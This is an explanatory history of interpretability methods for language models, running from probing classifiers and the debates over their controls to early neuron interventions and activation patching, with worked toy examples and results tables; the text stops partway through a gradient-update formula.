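# From Probing to Activation Patching: A History of Causal Tests in Language Model Interpretability

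## What it means to test a language model from the inside

Language model interpretability is the study of how a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, produces text. Much of the field now relies on causal tests. A researcher runs the model on some text, changes one of the numbers it computes along the way, lets the rest of the computation proceed, and measures how the output differs. Earlier work mostly observed those numbers. Researchers began changing them because observation can show that a model's internal state contains a piece of information, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, but not that the output depends on it.

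### From text to probabilities

A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next in a text. Tokens may be whole words, fragments of words or punctuation marks, and a typical vocabulary has tens of thousands of them. Models differ in how they split text. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a browser tool for people with no machine learning background.

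The model first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then revises these vectors, and a final calculation converts the last token's vector into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by dividing e raised to each token's logit by the sum of e raised to every logit in the vocabulary. To write a reply, the program picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again for the next token.

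A language model's weights are numbers set during training, and they then stay the same for every input. For each input, the model computes another set of numbers, called activations. Researchers change these activations in a causal test.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that dates from 2017. A transformer keeps a vector for each token position, called the residual stream. This vector has hundreds of entries in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. It starts as the vector for the token itself. Each layer computes something from the stream's current state and adds the result to it, so the stream at any depth is the original token vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel,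 because it does no processing of its own and layers affect one another only through what they add to it.

A layer has two parts, and the first is attention. It consists of several attention heads that work in parallel and move information between positions. At each position, a head computes weights over only that position and earlier ones, takes the weighted average of their vectors, transforms the result, and adds it to the stream. For example, given the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of", the model makes its prediction at the last position, "of", whose stream initially contains nothing about any landmark. To predict "Rome", heads must carry information from the position of "Colosseum" to the last position.

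The feed-forward part of the layer then works on each position separately. It computes a large set of numbers, called neurons, typically four times as many as the stream has entries. Each neuron has a fixed vector, which the layer adds to the stream in proportion to how active the neuron is. Researchers can intervene on components such as neurons, heads and whole layer outputs. GPT-3, a model from 2020, has a great many of these components, spread across 96 layers.

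The design is additive, and the step from the finished vector to the logits is linear, apart from a rescaling that researchers can usually treat as constant. Each logit is therefore a sum, with one term for every head and every feed-forward layer. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) writes out this sum in full.

The first experiments in this history used an older design, the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads a sentence one word at a time and updates a set of memory cells at each word. *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2019) describes three gates, with values between 0 and 1, that control each cell. The forget gate sets how much old content the cell keeps, the input gate sets how much new content enters, and the output gate sets how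 much of the cell's content the rest of the network receives.

### Presence, use and route

After the word "these", a competent model gives "apples" a higher probability than "apple". A researcher looking at an activation at the position of "these" can ask whether it contains the information that the word is plural, whether the model uses that information, and what route the information takes to the output. Each question needs a different kind of evidence.

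Presence is the easiest to establish. The researcher collects the activation on many inputs, labels each input as singular or plural, and trains a probe, a small classifier that predicts the label from the activation. If the probe does well on inputs it was not trained on, the information can be extracted from the activation. Belinkov's survey *Probing Classifiers* (2021) attributes the method's main weakness to its set-up, in which researchers train the probe after the model and score it without regard to the model's original task. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with good enough instruments could work out from the ripples what word the letters spelled, but that would not be evidence that the pond represents the word.

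Whether a model uses a piece of information depends on what would happen if that information were different. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), a philosophy paper, suggests testing this for "these" by editing the model's representation of the word from plural to singular and checking whether "apple" becomes more likely than "apples". People seem to think of this kind of test without much prompting. Before building their tool, Lincroft and colleagues ran a workshop where thirteen philosophy graduate students tried the logit lens. This technique applies the model's final scoring step to the stream at earlier layers, so that each intermediate state appears as a list of likely tokens. When asked what else they would want, several of the students described a way to check whether the model used the information the lens had revealed.

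Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, distinguish prediction from intervention by the quantity each estimates. Their running example is a chatbot that refuses harmful requests. If an activation in some layer predicts refusal, a researcher may say that refusal is decodable from that layer. If replacing the activation changes how often the model refuses, the researcher may say that intervening there changes refusal under the conditions tested. Prediction alone cannot support the claim about intervening, because an earlier layer might encode a different concept that affects both the activation and the refusal.

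### A network small enough to check by hand

One example is a toy network with two inputs, x1 and x2, each either 0 or 1. Two hidden units copy them, so h1 = x1 and h2 = x2. The output is 3 times h1.

When the network's input is x1 = 1, x2 = 1, its output is 3. A probe that reads x2 from h2 is right on every possible input because h2 always equals x2. But if we change h2 from 1 to 0 and leave everything else as it was, the output is still 3. If we change h1 from 1 to 0 instead, the output falls to 0.

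A probe reading x1 from h1 would also score 100 percent. A probe can therefore score perfectly both on a unit that fully determines the output and on one that has no effect on it. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) notes, in summarising earlier work, that probing accuracy is in this sense no evidence of whether a model uses the information.

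Correlated inputs make the observer's task harder. Suppose x1 and x2 always agree in the available data. Then h2 also predicts the output perfectly, since the output is 3 whenever h2 is 1 and 0 whenever h2 is 0. More data of this kind would never reveal that h2 is idle, but a single intervention does.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) gives a slightly richer example of the same kind, a network that adds three numbers. One hidden unit holds the sum of the first two numbers, another holds the third number, and one more holds the total, but the output weights pick out only the total. On the input 1, 2, 3, the units hold 3, 3 and 6, and the output is 6. Somebody who probed the network might well conclude that it adds the first two numbers and then adds the third, because the first two units encode those values perfectly, but the network doesn't use either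 unit to produce its output.

An intervention can also show which route an effect takes through a network. Suppose the toy network has an extra unit in a later layer, h3 = h1, and its output is h1 plus 2 times h3. The output is still 3 times x1, and switching h1 from 1 to 0 still lowers it by 3. But if we hold h3 at its old value of 1 during the switch, the output drops only from 3 to 2. h1 therefore contributes 1 of the original drop of 3 directly and the other 2 through h3. Statisticians formalise this division as direct and indirect effects. In a transformer, every layer adds to a stream that all later layers draw on, so both kinds of route are usually open.

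### What an intervention is

An intervention sets an activation to a chosen value during a run and lets the rest of the computation proceed. The idea comes from a theory of causation, summarised by Millière and Buckner, in which X is a direct cause of Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probabilities of Y's values, while everything else stays fixed. Biologists use the same principle when they knock out a gene to see what it does. Neural networks suit such experiments unusually well because they are what Geiger and colleagues call "completely closed and controlled systems", and a researcher can repeat any run with only one thing changed.

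The researcher still has to decide what to put in place of the original value. There are three usual sources: zero, an average over many inputs, and the value the same component took on another input. The choice matters more than it might seem. Alter the toy network so that h1 = x1 + 10, with the output still 3 times h1. In normal operation h1 is either 10 or 11, and the output is either 30 or 33. Take an input with x1 = 1, where the output is 33:

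| Replacement for h1 | New value of h1 | New output |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 |
| Average (x1 is 0 and 1 equally often) | 10.5 | 31.5 |
| Value from an input with x1 = 0 | 10 | 30 |

Using zero produces an output that the network would never give on any real input, and it suggests an effect of 33 when x1 makes a difference of 3. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, raise this objection to using zero in real models because it has no special meaning for a neuron whose ordinary resting value may be something else. They consider the average better justified. But replacing a component's value with either zero or the average removes all the information it was carrying, relevant or not. Removing a neuron that detects the word "dog" might make a model worse at choosing between "is" and "are" after that word, but we would learn little from this about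 how the model handles agreement in general.

Using a value from another input gives the researcher more control, because they choose how the two inputs differ. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" shows where the model processes the landmark. Patching in activations from an Italian version of the original prompt shows where the model keeps track of the language, and may leave the recall of the fact untouched. However, the researcher has to construct well-matched pairs, and the experiment finds only components sensitive to the chosen contrast. Researchers call an intervention ablation when it aims to remove a component's contribution, whichever replacement they use. Activation patching means copying in a value from a run on another input. Researchers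 can copy from an altered prompt into the original or the other way round, and the direction affects what the result means.

Lincroft and colleagues demonstrated patching on a real model. Given "The Colosseum is in the city of", the model predicted "Rome". They then ran it on a matching prompt about the Eiffel Tower and copied the residual stream at the word "Tower" in layer 20 into the same layer of the Colosseum run. This changed the prediction to "Paris".

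Most patches do not flip the model's answer, so an experiment needs a finer measure of the output. Researchers usually use the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one. If "Rome" has a logit of 12 and "Paris" 9, the difference is 3, which makes "Rome" about 20 times as probable as "Paris". A single logit is hard to interpret, since adding the same amount to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The difference also cancels out the effect of any component that merely favours city names in general. Heimersheim and Nanda point out a further drawback of using probabilities, which is that adding 2 to a logit might raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. The logit difference changes roughly in proportion to what each component adds to the stream. However, it can rise because the wrong answer's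 logit fell while the right answer's did not rise, so they advise checking the two logits separately.

Work on LSTMs used a coarser version of the same comparison. Lakretz and colleagues gave their model openings such as "the boy near the cars" and counted a success whenever "greets" was more likely than "greet". This yes-or-no score misses any change too small to switch which verb is more likely.

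The history begins around 2015 with probes and growing doubts about what their scores meant. A few years later, researchers made the first, fairly crude interventions on language models by switching off a neuron or pushing a hidden state in some direction and observing the effect. From 2020, they used ideas from statistics and the theory of causation to give such experiments a common form, and they soon moved from testing single components to testing the connections between them. Since 2023, much of the work has gone into searching larger models faster and determining how much researchers can conclude from a successful patch.

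## Probing classifiers and the doubts about them, 2015 to 2021

Before neural networks became standard in language processing, a researcher could usually find out how a program handled grammar by reading its code. Engineers built translation systems from explicit parts, such as phrase tables and rules over parse trees, and chose by hand which features of a word a classifier would consider. In a neural translation system, everything between the input sentence and its translation consists instead of vectors shaped by training. By the mid-2010s these systems worked well, but it was hard to tell what grammar, if any, they had learned.

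Linguists had already labelled large collections of text by hand with parts of speech and parse trees, so researchers could use probing to check whether a network's vectors predicted those labels.

### How a probe works

Suppose we want to know whether the sixth layer of a language model encodes the tense of a sentence's main verb. Probing for it takes four steps.

1. Take a trained model and freeze it, so that none of its weights change from here on.
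2. Run the model on several thousand sentences and save the sixth-layer activation for each, together with a label, "past" or "present".
3. Train the probe to predict the label from the activation.
4. Test the probe on sentences that it did not see in training, and report the percentage it gets right.

The simplest probe is linear. It multiplies the activation by a matrix of learned weights, adds a constant for each label, and uses the softmax function to turn the results into probabilities. A multi-layer probe first passes the activation through one or more layers of neurons, which lets it pick up more complicated patterns.

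Only the probe's weights change during training, so its predictions can draw on both the information in the frozen activations and whatever the probe has learned from the labelled examples. Much of the later argument was about how to tell these apart.

### From word vectors to parse trees

Belinkov traces probing to two papers from 2015, one by Arne Köhn and one by Abhijeet Gupta and colleagues. Both trained classifiers on word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector regardless of the sentence it appears in. Until then, researchers had mostly judged embeddings by whether adding them improved a larger system. Probes showed in more detail what the vectors contained.

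In 2016 Xing Shi, Inkit Padhi and Kevin Knight applied the idea to the hidden states of a neural translation system, to see how much syntax it had learned from plain sentence pairs. Yossi Adi and colleagues probed vectors representing whole sentences for properties such as the sentence's length and the words in it. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio probed image networks, and compared their probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network. By 2018 Alexis Conneau and colleagues had assembled a standard set of probing tasks, including identifying the tense of the main verb and whether its subject was singular or plural.

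Researchers inferred a good deal from probe scores, and Belinkov collected some of their statements. Conneau and colleagues took a successful tense probe to mean that the model was "storing readable tense information". Dieuwke Hupkes and colleagues, who called their probes diagnostic classifiers, wrote that "low accuracy suggests this information is not represented in the hidden state". Adi and colleagues hedged a little more, allowing that a property might be present but not encoded "in a useful way". Hupkes and colleagues also treated a probe's success as a clue to how a network performed its task, and they preferred linear probes because a more complex probe might infer features that the network itself did not use.

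Two models from 2018, ELMo and BERT, gave researchers much richer vectors. ELMo is built from LSTMs, and BERT is a transformer from Google. Both learn from large amounts of raw text and give a word a different vector in each sentence. BERT learns by filling in masked words, so its attention heads draw on words to the right as well as to the left.

*What do you learn from context?* (Tenney, Xia and colleagues, 2019) introduced edge probing, a common format for a suite of grammatical and semantic tasks. The probe receives only the vectors for one or two marked stretches of a sentence and has to label them. For example, it might receive the vectors for "I" and "sure" from "I am not sure how reliable that is" and have to identify "I" as the subject. In another task, it decides whether "the followers" and "they" refer to the same people. Because the probe receives nothing else, it can do better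 than guessing from the words alone only if the model has already brought some of the surrounding context into their vectors.

The most striking result of this period concerned whole parse trees. A dependency parse links each word to the word it depends on. In "The chef who went to the store was out of food", "chef" is one link away from "was", while "store" is four links away, even though "store was" appears as a pair in the text. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for these distances in the geometry of the word vectors. Their structural probe consists of a single matrix B. For two words with vectors hᵢ and hⱼ, the predicted tree distance is

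d(i, j) = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² = (B(hᵢ − hⱼ))ᵀ(B(hᵢ − hⱼ))

The probe subtracts one word's vector from another's, transforms the result with a matrix B, and takes the squared length as the predicted distance between the two words in the parse tree. Training picks the B that brings these predictions as close as possible to the true distances in a hand-parsed corpus, averaged over all pairs of words in each sentence. To recover a tree for a new sentence, the researcher computes every pairwise distance and finds the set of links that joins all the words with the smallest total distance. The links in this tree have no direction. A second matrix supplies the directions, and it is trained so that the squared length of a word's transformed vector matches the word's depth in the tree.

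Hewitt and Manning found matrices that worked for both ELMo and BERT, but none that worked for their baselines, which included ELMo's context-free word vectors. According to the website Oliver's Notes, the probe recovered 79.8 percent of the links from layer 7 of the smaller BERT model and 82.5 percent from layer 15 of the larger one, though neither model had been given parse trees during training.

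In his blog post on the work, *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, Hewitt wrote that a probe cannot show whether a model learns a phenomenon, only whether the model encodes it in a form that this particular probe can extract. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (Hall Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) compared the structural probe with a more conventional parser of the same size, and the parser scored 11.1 points higher in English. A figure such as 82.5 percent therefore depends on the design of the probe as well as on what BERT encodes.

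### High scores from untrained networks

An obvious check is to probe an untrained network. In 2018 Kelly Zhang and Samuel Bowman probed LSTMs with random weights for part of speech, and these probes scored almost as well as probes on trained networks. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, made the same comparison across the edge probing tasks, keeping ELMo's trained word vectors and replacing all the weights above them with random ones. The table gives probe accuracy in percent, and its two contextual columns come from the first layer above the word vectors.

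| Task | Word vectors alone | Random layer | Trained layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 91.3 | 95.7 | 97.8 |
| Phrase type | 75.9 | 77.6 | 86.4 |
| Dependency type | 80.9 | 90.3 | 94.0 |
| Named entities | 92.3 | 93.5 | 95.0 |
| Semantic roles | 81.1 | 84.4 | 91.9 |
| Coreference | 89.9 | 90.7 | 92.9 |
| Relations between nouns | 55.8 | 69.1 | 75.2 |

A random layer mixes each word's vector with those of its neighbours without using grammar. The result still contains the identities of the word and its neighbours in scrambled form, and a probe with enough labelled examples can learn to recover them. For dependency types, a trained layer adds 13.1 points to the score from word vectors alone, and a random layer adds 9.4. For phrase types, a trained layer adds 10.5 points and a random layer adds only 1.7.

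A probe's 97.8 percent accuracy on parts of speech is hard to interpret without knowing that a probe on a random layer gets 95.7 percent. The same comparison shows that training contributed something in every task, and a lot in some. This doubt is fairly easy to address, since anyone who runs a probe can also run it on a random network, but it raises the question of how much of the accuracy comes from the probe itself.

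### Probes that memorise

Most English words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe that can identify a word can tag it by memorising that word's usual tag. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a way to measure how well a probe can memorise tags like this.

Hewitt and Liang randomly assigned each distinct word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags used in a standard corpus of English. A word kept the same tag in every sentence. Knowledge of English doesn't help with this task, so a probe can do well only by identifying the word from its activation and memorizing that word's tag. They called this a control task and defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

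They tried several probes on ELMo's first contextual layer:

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear, limited to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The four probes were almost equally accurate on real tags but differed widely on random ones. The large multi-layer probe learned the random tags almost as well as the real ones, so we can't infer from its 97.3 percent accuracy on real tags how much of the grammar was in ELMo. Even the linear probe got 71.2 percent of the random tags right. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 barely reduced accuracy on the real task, which suggests that the probes in common use were much bigger than they needed to be. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the probe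 during training, was the most popular method of keeping probes simple, but it did not reliably help.

The results were starker for dependency links, where the probe has to find the word that each word depends on. For the control version, Hewitt and Liang again chose at random, this time whether each vocabulary word would always point to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. The probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3 percent on the real links and 93.0 percent on the random ones.

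Selectivity could also change how researchers compared layers. Several papers had found that part-of-speech accuracy was slightly higher on ELMo's first contextual layer than on its second, and the linear probe gave the same result, 97.2 percent to 96.6. But selectivity was higher on the second layer, at 31.4 compared with 26.0 on the first. Hewitt and Liang suggested that the first layer's lead in accuracy might come from word identity being easier to read there. Selectivity also separated the second layer from an untrained network more clearly than accuracy did. The probe reached 96.3 percent on the untrained network, close enough to the second layer's accuracy to suggest that the layer had learned nothing about parts of speech, but its selectivity there was only 20.6.

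Hewitt and Liang also examined the probes' mistakes. In names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", the multi-layer probe often tagged "Systems" as a plural proper noun, an error that the linear probe made far less often. They guessed that the larger probe had detected separate signs of plurality and of being a name, and had combined them itself. If so, the probe created the combined category, which need not exist anywhere in ELMo. Alain and Bengio had compared probes to thermometers, but Hewitt and Liang proposed comparing them to craftspeople, whose work depends on their own skill as well as on their materials.

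Control tasks suit properties of individual words, but it is less clear how to build one for a property of a whole sentence, as Belinkov notes. They also assume that a weaker probe is a better instrument, a view not everyone shared.

### Information and effort

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argued instead, in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, that if the purpose of probing is to find out how much information an activation holds about a property, researchers should always use the most accurate probe they can get, however complex it is.

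Their argument starts from a standard definition. Let T be the property and R the activation. The mutual information between them is

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

where H(T) is the uncertainty about the property before seeing the activation, in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Nobody can compute the second term directly, but a probe gives an upper limit on it. The average of −log₂ of the probability that the probe assigns to the right label can never be lower than the true remaining uncertainty.

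A property with two equally common values, such as singular and plural, has an entropy H(T) of 1 bit. A probe that always gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 leaves about 0.15 bits of uncertainty, so the activation holds at least 0.85 bits of information about the property. If a larger probe on the same activation raises that probability to 0.99, the activation must hold at least 0.985 bits. Both bounds are correct, and the second is closer to the true amount. On this view, Hewitt and Liang's question of whether the representation encodes the structure or the probe has learned the task is a "false dichotomy", because a probe can only learn the task from information in the representation.

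Pimentel and colleagues themselves pointed out an awkward consequence of this reasoning. BERT computes its activations from the sentence alone, so they cannot contain more information about its grammar than the sentence does. They cannot contain less either if no two sentences produce the same activations, which is almost certain with vectors of real numbers. BERT's vectors therefore contain exactly as much information about a sentence's syntax as the sentence itself. The same would be true of an untrained network's vectors or an encrypted copy of the text.

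Pimentel and colleagues instead proposed measuring how much more information BERT's vector for a word contains than a context-free vector for the same word, a baseline they called a control function. For parts of speech, BERT's vectors contained more information than the baseline in only five of the eleven languages tested. For dependency labels, they contained more in every language, but by 12 percent at most. The researchers concluded that probing for part of speech is not very informative, since the word alone is nearly enough to predict it. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020) later showed in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* that control tasks and control functions are nearly the same check if the control is randomised.

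The two camps were measuring different things. Pimentel and colleagues are right that a weak probe underestimates the information in an activation. But if the raw text already contains all of the information, the interesting effect of training is on how easy the information is to extract, not how much there is. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledged that the field needed a proper definition of ease of extraction.

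Voita and Titov framed probing as a communication problem. Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If they share a probe that gives the right label a probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit when p is 0.5 and about 0.015 bits when p is 0.99. Bob doesn't start with a trained probe, so the total must also include the bits needed to get him one.

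In the version of this scheme that is easiest to run, called online coding, Alice sends the first 0.1 percent of the labels without any probe. If there are K possible labels, each one costs log₂ K bits. Alice and Bob then train identical probes on those labels, and Alice uses hers to send the next batch, which takes them to 0.2 percent. They retrain on everything sent so far and carry on in this way, roughly doubling the amount each time, until Bob has all the labels. The total cost is

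L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels in the next batch)

where t₁ is the number of labels in the first batch and pᵢ is the probability given by the probe trained on the first i batches. A simple rule that shows up after a few examples makes almost all of the later labels cheap. A memorised list of words stays expensive for much longer, because each new word comes as a surprise. The description length L thus combines how accurate the probe ends up with how hard it was to get there.

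Voita and Titov measured description length for Hewitt and Liang's real and random tags, using a large probe with two hidden layers. On ELMo's first contextual layer, accuracy was 97.5 percent for the real tags and 91.9 percent for the random ones. The description lengths were 96 kilobits for the real tags and 515 for the random ones, compared with about 5,100 to send the tags without a probe. On the context-free word vectors, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3 percent) than on the real ones (93.7 percent), but the description length was still shorter for the real tags, at 173 kilobits compared with 302.

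A second version of the method penalizes the probe's weights directly and prunes what the probe doesn't need. The probe's two hidden layers started with 1,000 units each. On the first contextual layer, pruning left 55 and 35 units for the real tags, compared with 272 and 260 for the random ones. Training thus determined the right size for the probe, which Hewitt and Liang had to search for by hand.

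Description length separated trained from untrained networks more clearly than accuracy did. On part-of-speech tagging in the edge probing suite, accuracy was 97.8 percent for the trained network and 95.7 percent for the untrained one, while the description lengths were 192 and 294 kilobits. When Voita and Titov changed only the random seed, the ranking of ELMo's first two contextual layers by accuracy sometimes changed, but the ranking by description length stayed the same.

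### Properties a model has no use for

All of this work made probes better measuring tools. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020, final version 2021), Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy instead asked whether a high probe score means that the model needed the property for its task.

Ravichander and colleagues trained models to perform natural language inference. Given two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, the model decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. The training data came from MultiNLI, a collection of 392,702 sentence pairs. For one dataset, they kept only the 69,652 pairs where the main verbs of both sentences were in the past tense, so that a model couldn't use tense to tell one answer from another. For comparison, they trained the same kind of model on an equally large random sample of the full data, where tense does vary. They built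 similar control datasets with only singular subjects and only singular objects.

They then froze all the models and trained probes on a separate set of sentences in which the property did vary. The words that carried the property in the probe's test sentences never appeared in that role in its training sentences, so the probe could not memorise them. The table shows probe accuracy in percent for one type of model, an LSTM that reads each sentence in both directions and averages its hidden states. Guessing would score 50. The middle columns are for models that started with ready-made word vectors, and the last two are for those that learned their word vectors from scratch.

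| Property | Property varies | Property constant | Varies, from scratch | Constant, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 | 63.8 | 63.1 |
| Subject number | 79.5 | 78.8 | 68.5 | 69.1 |
| Object number | 76.1 | 75.5 | 63.9 | 63.8 |

The probe performed almost equally well whether or not the property could have helped the model. The models trained on past-tense pairs also did no worse at their actual task, getting 65.1 percent of past-tense test pairs right, compared with 63.5 percent for the models trained on mixed data.

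Much of the information evidently came from the pretrained word vectors, since scores fell sharply without them. Probing such a model therefore partly measures what its word vectors carried over from an earlier task. But even models that started from scratch scored well above chance, and there was still no gap in scores between the two kinds of training data.

Ravichander and colleagues built an artificial task in which a model had to determine whether two strings of letters started with the same letter, either a or b. They inserted the letter c at a random position in a randomly chosen half of the strings, so its presence had nothing to do with the answer. Probes could still detect from the model's vectors whether a string contained a c, with accuracy well above chance. When the researchers made the model smaller, its accuracy on the main task stayed about the same, but the probe's accuracy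 fell. This fits the idea that a network with more capacity than its task requires retains information it doesn't use. Making the probe larger did not consistently improve its accuracy, so the result was not due to an overly powerful probe.

Ravichander and colleagues tested only LSTMs and a simpler type of model that adds up word vectors, leaving transformers for later work. Their results show that a probe would give the same reading whether or not a model relies on tense. They don't prove that a model trained on ordinary data ignores tense, and such a model might well rely on it. The researchers thought that a failed probe could be more informative than a successful one, although a probe may also fail because it is too simple for the way the property is encoded.

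### What better controls leave open

Researchers can answer most of the doubts about probing with better experiments. A random network gives a baseline for the score, a control task shows whether the probe is memorising, and description length measures how much effort the extraction took. Together, these methods support claims such as "tense is easier to read from this layer than from that one".

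None of these measures can show that a model uses what the probe has found. For example, in the toy network described earlier, the simplest possible probe reads the idle unit without error, after a few examples and with a minimal description length.

Belinkov criticised the separation between a probe and the model it is used to study. A probe's score does not depend on the model's own answers, so improving the probe or its data cannot connect the score to what the model does. He wrote in 2021 that early work had largely taken that connection for granted.

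Evidence was mixed on how often models use the properties that probes can extract from them. A 2017 study of machine translation found that tense could be extracted from the part of the system that reads the source sentence, but that some of this information might be lost when the system wrote the translation. Charles Lovering and colleagues, by contrast, found that the more easily a property could be extracted, as measured by description length, the more a model's predictions tended to be consistent with it. The first studies that used probes to change a model's activations also disagreed. Mario Giulianelli and colleagues concluded in 2018 that probes can find features that a model uses, while results from a later method called amnesic probing suggested that they do not always do so.

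Belinkov advised matching the method to the question. Controls and description length help assess how extractable a property is, but finding out whether a model uses it requires an intervention. He also pointed out that a probe can only look for properties that somebody has thought of and labelled in advance. This division of labour between methods has lasted. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, consider probes most productive as a source of hypotheses, which researchers then test with causal methods such as activation patching.

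## First interventions: switching off neurons and correcting hidden states, 2017 to 2019

Brain researchers have long damaged parts of the brain to find out what those parts do. In the early nineteenth century the French physiologist Pierre Flourens removed parts of animals' nervous systems and watched which abilities they lost. By the late 1980s researchers were removing units from small neural networks, mainly to trim them. Mozer and Smolensky, in *Skeletonization*, defined a unit's relevance as the network's error without the unit minus its error with it, and deleted the least relevant units. Measuring this directly takes a full pass through the training data for every unit, so they multiplied each unit's output by a coefficient, normally 1, and used the slope of the error at 1 to estimate the effect of setting the coefficient to 0. In one test, four inputs had correlations of 1.0, 0.6,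 0.2 and 0 with the right answer, and the network needed only the first. The trained weights followed the correlations, at 3.15, 1.23, 0.83 and −0.01, but the relevance was 5.36 for the first input and almost zero for the others.

### Setting neurons by hand

An early intervention on a language model came out of work on classifying reviews. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained an LSTM with 4,096 units solely to predict the next byte (roughly the next character) in 82 million Amazon product reviews. They then trained a linear probe on its final state to separate positive from negative reviews, and found that the probe relied almost entirely on one unit. A threshold on this unit alone classified 92.30 percent of a set of film reviews correctly, compared with 92.88 percent for a probe on all 4,096 units.

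The result so far came from probing. Radford and colleagues then held the unit at +1 or −1 while the model wrote new reviews. At +1 it produced lines such as "Best hammock ever!", and at −1 lines such as "A waste of time and money." The negative reviews sometimes included praise. The evidence is a list of samples, with no success rate and no comparison with fixing another unit, though the contrast between the two sets is obvious.

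Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, measured this kind of control. Their translation systems had an encoder that processes the source sentence and a decoder that produces the translation. To find important neurons without labels, they trained several models on different sets of United Nations documents and guessed that a neuron matters if separately trained models develop a similar one. Their simplest ranking scored each of the encoder's 500 neurons by its highest correlation with any neuron in another model.

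They tested the ranking by setting neurons to zero after the encoder had finished and before the decoder started. They measured the effect in BLEU, a 0-to-100 measure of overlap with human translations. In an English–Spanish model, zeroing the top 50 neurons lowered BLEU by 15 to 20 points, compared with only 2 or 3 for the bottom 50.

Bau and colleagues also tried to change specific features of a translation. To turn a past-tense verb into the present, they replaced a neuron's activation at that verb with

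α = μ₁ + β(μ₁ − μ₂)

where μ₁ is the neuron's average on past-tense words, μ₂ is its average on present-tense words, and β is a number chosen by trial. Setting β to −1 gives exactly the present-tense average, and more negative values overshoot it. Changing one neuron turned past into present in 67 percent of cases and present into past in 49 percent. The best results for grammatical number and gender were 37 and 21 percent, using five neurons each, and adding more neurons did not help. Bau and colleagues suspected that these properties are spread more widely through the network than tense is.

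Larger changes to a neuron did not always help either. In one example, a moderate change to a neuron linked to grammatical number turned the Spanish for "the interested parties" into a correct singular, "La parte interesada". A larger change produced "Gran útil", roughly "great useful", which is singular but nonsensical.

### Correcting a hidden state in mid-sentence

In these experiments, researchers set neurons to values they had chosen in advance. Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, instead used a probe to decide how to change a whole hidden state. They worked with an LSTM language model trained by Kristina Gulordava and colleagues, which had two layers of 650 units. They tested subject-verb agreement across intervening words, as in "An official estimate issued in 2003 suggests". Agreement is hardest when a noun that differs in number from the subject, called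 an attractor, comes between the subject and the verb.

Giulianelli and colleagues first looked for where the model's mistakes began by training probes to predict, from each part of the LSTM, whether the verb should be singular or plural. On the second layer's memory cells, the probes averaged 91 percent accuracy in sentences where the model later preferred the right verb, and 65 percent where it preferred the wrong one. They then trained a separate probe for each position in the sentence and tested it at every other position. In the sentences the model got wrong, accuracy was already lower at the subject, before any attractor had appeared, which made the subject a natural place to intervene.

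The intervention went as follows.

1. Train four probes to predict the verb's number, one for the hidden state and one for the memory cells of each layer.
2. Run the language model on a test sentence up to and including the subject, then pause it.
3. Apply the probes and compare their predictions with the correct number.
4. Calculate how the probe's error would change with each activation, and shift the activations a small way in the direction that reduces the error.
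5. Let the model read the rest of the sentence from the altered state, and check which form of the verb it prefers.

Training a probe uses the same kind of error gradient, but it adjusts the probe's weights and leaves the activations alone. Here the probe stays fixed and the activations move. For a logistic probe with weights w, which gives the plural a probability p, the update is

a_new = a − η(p − y)w

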